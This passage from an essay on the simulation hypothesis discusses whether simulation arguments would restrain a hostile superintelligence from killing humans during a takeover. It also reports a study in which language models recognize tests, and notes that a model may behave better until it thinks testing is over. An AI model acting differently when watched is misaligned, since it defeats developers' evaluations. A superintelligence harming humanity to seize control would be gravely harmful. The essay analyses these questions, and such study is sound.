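Soares also objected that the simulators would have to guess what each hostile AI wanted, since some would want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. This matters less when the simulators run the AI, because they can find out what it wants and reward it accordingly. But they have to simulate a realistic range of AIs. If an AI could tell that its design was common in base reality and very rare in simulations, or the reverse, the odds would no longer be n to F.

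### Whether the AI could tell that its world is real

Soares argues, mainly in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, that a superintelligence would recognize base reality when it reached it. Base reality contains far more computing power than any simulation that people could build. It also explains where the AI came from, since the AI's hardware is made of the same stuff as the world that produced it. Some features would be hard to fake, such as a stock market's reaction to a superintelligence's trades, which may depend on the brains of real traders. If the AI can solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring certain large numbers, it must have access to a lot of computing power.

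These are good reasons to think that an AI could see through a simulation run by present-day humans. Matolcsi accepts that but has in mind simulators who control many galaxies, and the same evidence is much weaker against a simulation run by them. They could easily simulate the traders' brains. If the AI factors a number with a planet-sized computer, it learns that any simulators can supply that much computing power, but they may have a million such computers.

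The AI would also need a great deal of computing to collect this evidence, and that computing might lead to termination. It can become more confident that it is in base reality by filling the solar system with computers and surviving, but only after it has already decided to take the risk. Matolcsi expects the AI's credence in being simulated to fall as it spreads through space, because few simulators would use the computing needed for such a large world. His plan works only if the AI has committed itself to sparing humans before then.

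A superintelligence that appeared to have reached base reality could still have another level above it. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* argues that any AI reading it is probably in a simulation that has an unknown number of levels and is meant to test whether the AI is kind to humans. An AI that broke out of one level could still be inside the test. It can't be certain that it has reached base reality, but it only needs enough confidence for the expected gain to outweigh the expected loss.

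*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* replies to Soares by imagining simulators who remove evidence of an outside world even from mathematics and logic. Nobody can change which numbers are prime, but simulators who controlled an AI's mind might be able to make it accept a false proof. Matolcsi similarly suggests that they could tamper with its estimate of humanity's chances. An AI that worried about this could not rely on its calculation of F or anything else, so this possibility weakens the case for cooperating as well as the case against it.

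### What the simulators might want

Suppose the AI does think there is a substantial chance that it is being simulated. Soares sees no particular reason why the simulators would reward it for being nice to humans. He says they might reward it for achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a species like ours have an obvious reason to simulate this moment in history and to care what happens to the humans in it.

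Matolcsi is right that the possible motives are not equally likely, but a small difference between them may not be enough to make sparing humans worthwhile. Suppose an AI is 90% confident that it is simulated and thinks that 10% of such simulations would give it ten planets for sparing humans. The expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.9 planets, while the expected loss is only 0.1 planets. If another 9% of simulations would give it ten planets for doing the opposite, the net expected reward falls to 0.09 planets, which is less than the expected loss. Miller and Turchin's maximizer would not reward either choice, since it only wants to see what happens.

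Soares also argues that a well-designed AI would ignore threats. If it has a reputation for giving in, others have a reason to threaten it, so it may do better to refuse even when a particular refusal leaves it worse off. This is a strong objection to the punishment in Nelson's plan. Matolcsi's ten planets are an offer rather than a threat, since making the offer leaves the AI no worse off. But he proposes different terms for an AI that only wants to survive or finish a limited task. If it refused to cooperate, it would have at most a 25% chance of staying on, which looks much more like a threat.

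A shutdown to save computing power is not a threat in this sense, because the simulators would not be trying to influence the AI and would stop the program even if they knew that it could not be deterred. The AI would gain nothing by ignoring the risk of such a shutdown. So a superintelligence could reject every attempt to control it with simulations and still have reason to worry about overloading a simulation it might be in.

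Soares also argues that the AI might have better uses for a planet. The choice is closer for an AI with modest goals, because it gains little from one more planet in base reality. He grants that such an AI might give up a little, but thinks it would more likely be almost certain that nobody would reward it for doing so. Matolcsi admits that some capable AIs might dismiss the argument, as many practical people do. He also thinks that an AI in a hurry to take over might kill a large part of humanity first, because being first to control the universe matters more to it than losing a few planets in a simulation. It would therefore be reckless to build a dangerous AI in the hope that this argument would restrain it.

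Bostrom writes in his FAQ that simulation-related considerations may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do, and that they bear on how humans should create one. He develops this in a 2024 paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. The "cosmic host" is whoever has the most influence over the universe at the largest scale, which could include simulators, alien civilizations, other superintelligences or a god. Their preferences and agreements may amount to a set of norms. Bostrom argues that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, instead of one that serves only human interests at everyone else's expense.

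This would affect how an AI is designed more than what it decides about any single experiment. A superintelligence built on Bostrom's advice would ask whether others had a legitimate objection to its project, as well as whether they could stop it. It would still have to guess what the norms were. Matolcsi, considering the same problem for humans, can think of little beyond ordinary morality, except perhaps being especially kind to young AIs, since their descendants might be the simulators.

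### What current models notice

Today's language models can often recognize when they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one random test and one random ordinary case, the best model they tried, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for their human baseline and 50% for guessing.

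A model can notice that it is being tested without believing that the universe is simulated. Its testers are people in the same world, using the same physics, and they leave ordinary clues such as an unlikely company name or a question copied from a published exam. The model can also compare the test with the many real companies and conversations it has learned about from text. A superintelligence wondering whether the whole universe is simulated would have no known examples of base reality to compare it with.

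The two kinds of suspicion also call for different decisions. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better until it thinks the test is over, which makes the result less useful to its developers. A superintelligence that suspects it is in a simulation has to decide whether to build a certain computer or run a certain experiment, and it may never be sure that nobody is running its world. An AI trained entirely in artificial environments would have an unusually direct reason to take the possibility of a simulation seriously, because it would know from its own history that someone had repeatedly placed it in worlds made to see what it would do.

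## Whether the risk can be reasoned about coherently

Every estimate of the shutdown risk, whether for a cosmic-ray search or a planet-sized computer, relies on guesses about the simulators. People base those guesses on our world's computers, historians and partygoers. If our world is a simulation, these may not resemble anything outside it.

### Evidence gathered inside a simulation

The simulation argument starts from the physics of computers. But if we conclude from it that we are simulated, the simulators may have invented that physics, so the argument seems to undermine its own premises.

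Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, then the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third of his alternatives is true. If we are not, we can trust our evidence about computing, and his original argument holds. Either way, he concludes, at least one of the three alternatives is true.

Turchin and colleagues defend the same kind of reasoning with a thought experiment about a dream. An apparently all-knowing alien tells you that you are dreaming. Even if you can't trust anything you hear in a dream, you can accept this claim. If the alien is real, it is right, and if it isn't real, you are dreaming about it, so you are dreaming either way. The reasoning works only for that one statement. If the alien adds that you will wake up in ten minutes, you have no reason to believe it, because a dreamed alien wouldn't know when your alarm will go off.

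Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, accuses Bostrom of doubting some evidence and trusting the rest without a good reason. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computing to show that vast numbers of simulations are possible. He also needs us to have no evidence about whether we are simulated, so that we set our credence by the fraction of observers who are. This means we can't appeal even to having real human hands. Birch finds it strange that we should know more about the limits of computing than about our own bodies.

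Greene replies that people in a simulation have real hands too, so nobody has to doubt their hands to accept the argument. This answers Birch's example but not the underlying problem. Simulated people also have real computers in the same sense, but the speed of those computers depends on the simulated laws of physics, and Bostrom needs to know what computers in base reality can do.

Birch also thinks the two conditional claims prove too little. If I am simulated, it doesn't follow that most people are, because the simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy just to run me. He compares us to someone wondering whether they carry a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If 60% of people carry it and you know nothing else, you should be 60% confident that you do. But suppose only people without it reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the true figure could be anything,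 and Birch sees no reason why your confidence should still be at least 60%.

Birch allows one exception, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. If a brain in a vat somewhere has exactly your experiences, you face self-locating uncertainty, meaning you don't know which of several observers with the same evidence you are. You don't have to doubt what the world is like, because you and the brain believe the same things and one of you learned them by actually observing the world. Birch concedes that this could rescue Bostrom's argument even if simulated experiences were not exact copies, as long as they were equally accurate about the limits of computing. He sees no reason to expect that they would be.

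The objection seems weaker once we count everyone who shares our evidence that computing power is plentiful. In one hypothetical universe, computing power is plentiful and one unsimulated history leads to 1,000 simulated ones. The simulators copy their own physics in 99 of these and make computing power look scarce in the rest. People therefore have our evidence in 100 histories, 99 of which are simulated. In a second universe, computing power is scarce. The unsimulated people there can see this, but the inhabitants of the single simulated history wrongly think computing power is plentiful. People with our evidence therefore have a 99% chance of being simulated in the first universe and a 100% chance in the second.

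The 99% figure requires simulators to copy their own physics fairly often. If they did so in only one simulated history out of 100,000, most people with our evidence would be in base reality. But simulators who rarely copy their own world run few ancestor simulations, which is Bostrom's second alternative. So his three-way argument survives, provided its third alternative is that we are simulated, not that most people are. Thomas agrees with Birch that simulated people could know little about the population of base reality, and has built a version of the argument meant to avoid this problem.

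Estimates of the simulators' motives are harder to defend. Bostrom's reply works because his conclusion holds whether or not we are simulated, but the risk of termination exists only if we are. In that case, his conditional claim establishes little more than that somebody's computer is running a simulation. Birch similarly thinks that a simulated observer could be confident of only one thing about the limits of computing, that at least one civilization could run at least one ancestor simulation. The observer could not tell from inside the simulation whether that civilization is short of memory or would discard a spoiled run.

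Estimates of overload have a similar weakness, because our simulators' computers might be less powerful than the ones we see around us. Birch points out that the simulators could simulate one observer who only seems to see powerful machines, without simulating any machines.

But some simulators would be easier to reason about than others. In an ancestor simulation, the simulators' history resembles ours, so human curiosity and programming habits are some guide to theirs. Suppose there is a 50% chance, if we are simulated, that our simulators are of this familiar kind, and a 0.2% chance, the figure reached earlier from Greene's premises, that such simulators would end our world over a discovery. We know nothing about the other simulators, so the chance that they would end it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The overall chance of termination is then between 0.1% and 50.1%. This range is too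 wide to be much use, but even its lower end is 1,000 times the one-in-a-million chance at which the test in the earlier example broke even. We therefore can't call a discovery safe just because we know nothing about strange simulators. Refusing to look could be just as dangerous, since we don't know how they would react to that either.

### What the simulators might want

When Hanson showed his essay to a mailing list in March 2001, the programmer Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s and objected that such speculation depends on the motives of whoever runs the simulation. In Hanson's example of a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, the program contains only the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it. If the customer goes for a walk, the program may erase the guests and use the computing power for people in the street. A guest who knew this would try to keep everyone at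 the party and make sure they enjoyed themselves. Saving for retirement would be pointless, and so would giving money to the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would not include that country.

Greene's historians would want nearly the opposite. They don't need to be amused, and they want a history that an unsimulated civilization could have had.

Turchin and colleagues consider a longer list of purposes and guess how many simulations each would need. Simulators who wanted to resurrect the dead might need to run history only once, and those who used simulated humans to work out what humanity values might need a few runs. Others might want to know why they have never met aliens, a puzzle called the Fermi paradox. They could simulate many young civilizations to see how often these destroy themselves, which Turchin and colleagues call a Fermi simulation.

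| Purpose of the simulation | What would probably end it | What the inhabitants should do |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment (Hanson) | A player gets bored or leaves | Be dramatic and keep famous people happy |
| Research into history (Greene) | A discovery spoils the data | Avoid simulation tests |
| Fermi simulation (Turchin and colleagues) | The civilization destroys itself or is clearly safe | Prevent catastrophes, though the run may end anyway |
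| Study of the first superintelligence (Turchin and colleagues) | The superintelligence arrives | Perhaps delay it |
| Resurrection of the dead (Turchin and colleagues) | Everyone's simulated life is over | Nothing special, since everyone moves on to an afterlife |

Whether an act is wise or reckless depends on the simulation's purpose. Confirming that the world is simulated might delight simulators who run it as entertainment, but ruin a simulation run to study history. In New Scientist (2002), Bostrom said that anyone who changed their life over the idea of living in a simulation would be "a mad loony". Hanson advised people to begin by working out the simulation's purpose, but nobody knows how to do this.

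There may be a few clues to what kind of simulation we might be in. Turchin and colleagues suggest that someone with a life like the Count of Monte Cristo's has more reason than a medieval peasant to suspect an entertainment simulation. Bostrom similarly suggests that world-famous people might feature in more simulations than other people, though he calls the reasoning "murky". Turchin and colleagues also argue that kind simulators would not create a world where children die of cancer, so ours are probably indifferent to suffering. But they admit that kind simulators might switch off people's consciousness during the worst pain and leave them with false memories of it. The clues can't rule out much if such explanations are possible.

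The uncertainty about purpose also affects Turchin and colleagues' ranking of ten ways a simulation could end. They put overload first, followed by the arrival of superintelligence, a simulated global catastrophe and an accumulation of glitches. The inhabitants' discovery that they are simulated is only fifth. The last is an unknown threshold, which might be a certain population, sentient computers, genetically engineered babies or the destruction of life on Mars. The ranking is a judgement, and anyone who thought that most simulations were of the kind Greene describes would surely move discovery up. Overload deserves its high place, though, because running out of computing power would be a problem for simulators with almost any purpose.

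Several writers doubt that there would be many simulations like our world. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks what the point would be, since researchers could learn a lot from simulating only a small place for a short time. Other recent critics add that a simulation might need very few resources and still never be run, because a civilization with finite resources has astronomically many such undemanding projects to choose from. They also expect most simulated worlds to show signs of being simulated, such as a visible creator or the lack of a coherent past, and they take our world's long and orderly history as evidence that it is real.

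These doubts lower the probability that we are simulated, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that 100 billion people live before anyone builds a simulation, and that their descendants create a billion billion digital minds. If only one in a million of those minds wrongly believes that it lives in the early period, that is a trillion minds, and about 91% of the people who seem to live in our period are simulated. Simulations whose inhabitants can tell they are simulated don't affect this figure, because those inhabitants don't have our evidence. The more serious possibility is that there are almost no convincing ancestor simulations, and nobody has shown otherwise. One reply is that our descendants might want to simulate us even if we are much simpler than they are, since humans are fascinated by how life began although the first cells were far simpler than we are.

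The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is more sceptical still. He thinks that most programs capable of producing a simulated mind would give it poor and chaotic experiences, so our rich and coherent ones suggest that we are not simulated. Simulators might prefer to create rich experiences, but he questions whether we have grounds for any view about their aims. Random fluctuations of matter might even have produced the computer, with nobody running it.

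Schwarz's question is fair, but it limits what both sides can claim. People who believe that there are many ancestor simulations must think that somebody has a reason to run them, and that reason is also evidence about when the simulators would stop. Believers who expect billions of research simulations can't claim to have no idea what researchers do with spoiled data. Someone who refuses to guess at motives can't dismiss Greene's warning as improbable, but also gives up most of the case for thinking that we are simulated.

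### When the possibilities point in opposite directions

Greene reports that the most common response to his warning is that it repeats Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence because an infinite reward, however unlikely, outweighs any finite loss. A classic objection, which Greene traces to Denis Diderot, is that there may be other gods who might reward the opposite bet, and simulators could vary in the same way.

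Greene distinguishes his argument from Pascal's by pointing out that his stakes are finite. An infinite reward multiplied by one in a billion is still infinite, so Pascal can't dismiss a rival god just because it is unlikely. When the losses are finite, we can subtract one risk from the other. If there is a 0.2% chance that simulators would end our world because we made a discovery, and a 0.1% chance that others would end it because we didn't, the discovery adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Greene thinks Hanson's advice on pleasing the simulators has more in common with Pascal's argument, though it doesn't rely on infinities either.

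He is right that finite stakes make the subtraction possible, but someone still has to estimate the numbers. In *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) describe simulators who might want us to find out that we are simulated. That possibility makes the numbers hard to estimate, and it is also why they reject a simple appeal to precaution.

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with the distant effects of ordinary acts. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple cases, where we can ignore the effects we can't foresee, from complex cases, where we can't ignore them. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which child. These effects spread for thousands of years and almost certainly matter more than the help did. They also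 don't tend to cancel out. Greaves points out that the sum of many random effects usually moves further from zero as more are added, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number.

Greaves argues that we can still decide what to do. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping her might too, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities have equal probability, so they cancel out in the *expected* value even though the actual effects will be large.

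The risks from many imaginable simulators cancel out. For example, we have no more reason to believe in a simulator that might end our world if somebody wears a green hat in Lisbon next Tuesday than in one that might end it if nobody does. These two possibilities therefore give us no reason to wear or avoid a green hat.

Greene's researchers and the simulators who want a discovery aren't symmetrical in this way. We believe that such researchers exist because scientists discard spoiled data, and that the other simulators exist because simulators may wonder whether they are simulated themselves. In Greaves's complex cases, as here, each side has specific reasons of a different kind, and we can't assume that they balance.

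Nor can we give every possibility an equal probability, because the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. Greaves uses the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. The probability that it is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we list ten colours. The same problem arises with the table above, where Greene's simulators get one half if the options are "research into history" and "anything else", but one fifth if we use the five rows.

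Suppose the probability that making the discovery ends the world could be anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, and so could the probability that failing to make it does. If the end of the world is a million times as bad as the knowledge is good, the expected value of the discovery could be anywhere from about −9,900 to +9,900 times the value of the knowledge, so the calculation doesn't help us decide whether to look.

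We can be fairly sure that building enormous computers would increase the risk of shutdown, even though we don't know how large they would have to be. Many simulators would have a reason to stop a world that uses too much computing power, but few would have a reason to stop one that uses too little. The exceptions, such as simulators who grow tired of waiting for a superintelligence, look like a small minority. For simulation tests, by contrast, we may not even know whether going ahead would raise the risk or lower it.

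This division assumes that Greaves's distinction is sound. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves thinks. If so, even the green hat case needs a better answer.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Finite stakes can still be large enough to cause trouble. Suppose a stranger claims to know the simulators and says that a trillion worlds, each with 10 billion people, will end unless you hand over your wallet. You think there is one chance in a million billion that this is true. The expected loss from refusing is then 10 million lives, so it seems you should hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, the stranger can threaten more worlds. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

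Some decision theorists conclude that we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within a day and didn't worry about it. Another argument is that the usual defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many gambles, fails when the probabilities are tiny. Someone who keeps paying to avoid one-in-a-million-billion disasters will almost certainly die without having prevented any. People also probably can't tell a probability of one in a million billion from one a thousand times smaller.

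With a cutoff, the answer depends awkwardly on how we group our choices. Suppose there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, a 1% chance that a given test would detect it, and a 0.2% chance that the simulators would respond by ending our world. The risk from one test is four in a million, far below Buffon's limit. If physicists run 100 different tests and the world is simulated, the chance that at least one test detects it is about 63%. The total risk is then about one in 4,000, which is above the limit. A committee that approved each test separately would therefore ignore a danger that it would have to take seriously if it reviewed the whole programme.

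Others defend the opposite policy of never ignoring a small probability. Saad writes that some catastrophes are so bad that their risk could easily be worth reducing even at a low probability. Greene's collider example relies on the same intuition. But physicists can study collisions to work out whether a figure such as 0.001% is justified. The probability of a shutdown by simulators comes from multiplying guesses together, and a reasonable range for it might include zero.

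It seems reasonable to treat the stranger's threat and Greene's warning differently. We take the threat seriously only because the stranger chose an enormous number, and we would take it more seriously if the number were larger. Greene's warning concerns one world and a chance that might be as high as one in 500 if a discovery is made. Someone who discounts tiny probabilities can still reasonably worry about the discovery, while thinking that any single test is very unlikely to lead to one.

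### What our survival so far shows

Bostrom published his argument in 2003, and people have discussed it openly for 23 years without the world ending. Suppose that we are simulated, and that there is a 50% chance that our simulators are intolerant and end 10% of the worlds that discuss the idea each year. The other simulators tolerate it. An intolerant simulator's world would survive 23 years with a probability of 0.9²³, or about 9%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that our simulators are intolerant falls to

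0.5 × 0.09 / (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 8%

If the intolerant simulators ended only 1% of such worlds a year, 79% would survive, and the chance that our simulators are intolerant would fall from 50% to 44%. Our survival is therefore good evidence against simulators that end such worlds quickly, but only weak evidence against those that end them slowly.

The physics tests support a similar but narrower conclusion. Physicists have published work on the cosmic-ray test since 2012, so simulators probably don't end a world as soon as its inhabitants start looking for evidence of a simulation. Greene's warning concerns worlds where somebody finds that evidence. Nobody has found any here, so our survival was just as likely whether a discovery would be fatal or harmless. Our survival is also not evidence about the risk from planet-sized computers or nested simulations, because nobody has built either.

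Turchin and colleagues distrust such evidence because nobody observes their own termination, but this selection effect doesn't always matter. Suppose 1,000 worlds have intolerant simulators of the first kind and 1,000 have tolerant ones. After 23 years, about 89 of the intolerant simulators' worlds and all 1,000 of the tolerant ones' worlds remain. A surviving world therefore has an 8% chance of having an intolerant simulator, the same result that Bayes' rule gave.

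The answer is less clear if all simulators are alike and we don't know which kind they are. Then either 89 worlds survive or 1,000 do, and people in every surviving world see the same thing. The bland indifference principle applies only within a single hypothesis about the world, so it gives us no reason to prefer the hypothesis with more survivors. Someone who considers only the people alive now could still give each kind of simulator a probability of 50%.

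A common reply uses the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, somebody in 2003 could have predicted that a world with intolerant simulators would probably not last until 2026, and can now treat its survival as evidence against such simulators. This seems right for people who remember 2003, though philosophers still disagree about which observers to include in such calculations.

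If we could see alien civilizations using vast amounts of computing power, we would know that our simulators allow it. Saad points out that we see none, which suggests that few civilizations in our universe have ever been able to trigger a shutdown. He thinks this should raise our estimate of the risk.

All of this assumes that the 23 years happened. Simulators could have started our world last week and given us false memories. Turchin and colleagues reply that producing the memories might itself require a simulation, but they admit that simulators could reuse one set for many short runs. The start date matters because they also apply a version of the doomsday argument. If the present is a random moment in the run, there is an even chance that we are in its second half. A run that began in 1900 would then have an even chance of ending within another 126 years, and one that began last week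 would have the same chance of ending within another week. This method can be used without a theory of the simulators' motives, but only by assuming a start date that nobody inside the simulation can check.

### What greater intelligence could settle

A superintelligence might make progress on some of these problems by reasoning alone. It might find a better rule for dividing belief among observers, or a way to treat tiny probabilities that doesn't depend on how we group our choices. It might also learn whether a computer can be conscious, and the worry would go away if it established that none can.

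It could also study how intelligent species evolve and what they come to value, and use this to estimate why civilizations run simulations and when they stop them. If it found that it would end its own simulations over a discovery, it would have some reason to expect the same of simulators like itself. That would give it better numbers for the decision rule in the previous section, but only for simulators who come from a world like ours. It would still have to guess how likely our simulators are to come from such a world.

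However intelligent they were, the inhabitants of a simulation could learn some facts about the world outside only if the simulators let the information in. These include how much computing power the simulators have, when they started the program and what they want from it. A pop-up message of the kind Bostrom imagines would show that our world is simulated, and so would being brought up into the simulators' level of reality. But the simulators could say whatever suited their purpose, and people who had moved up a level could not rule out that the new level was also simulated.
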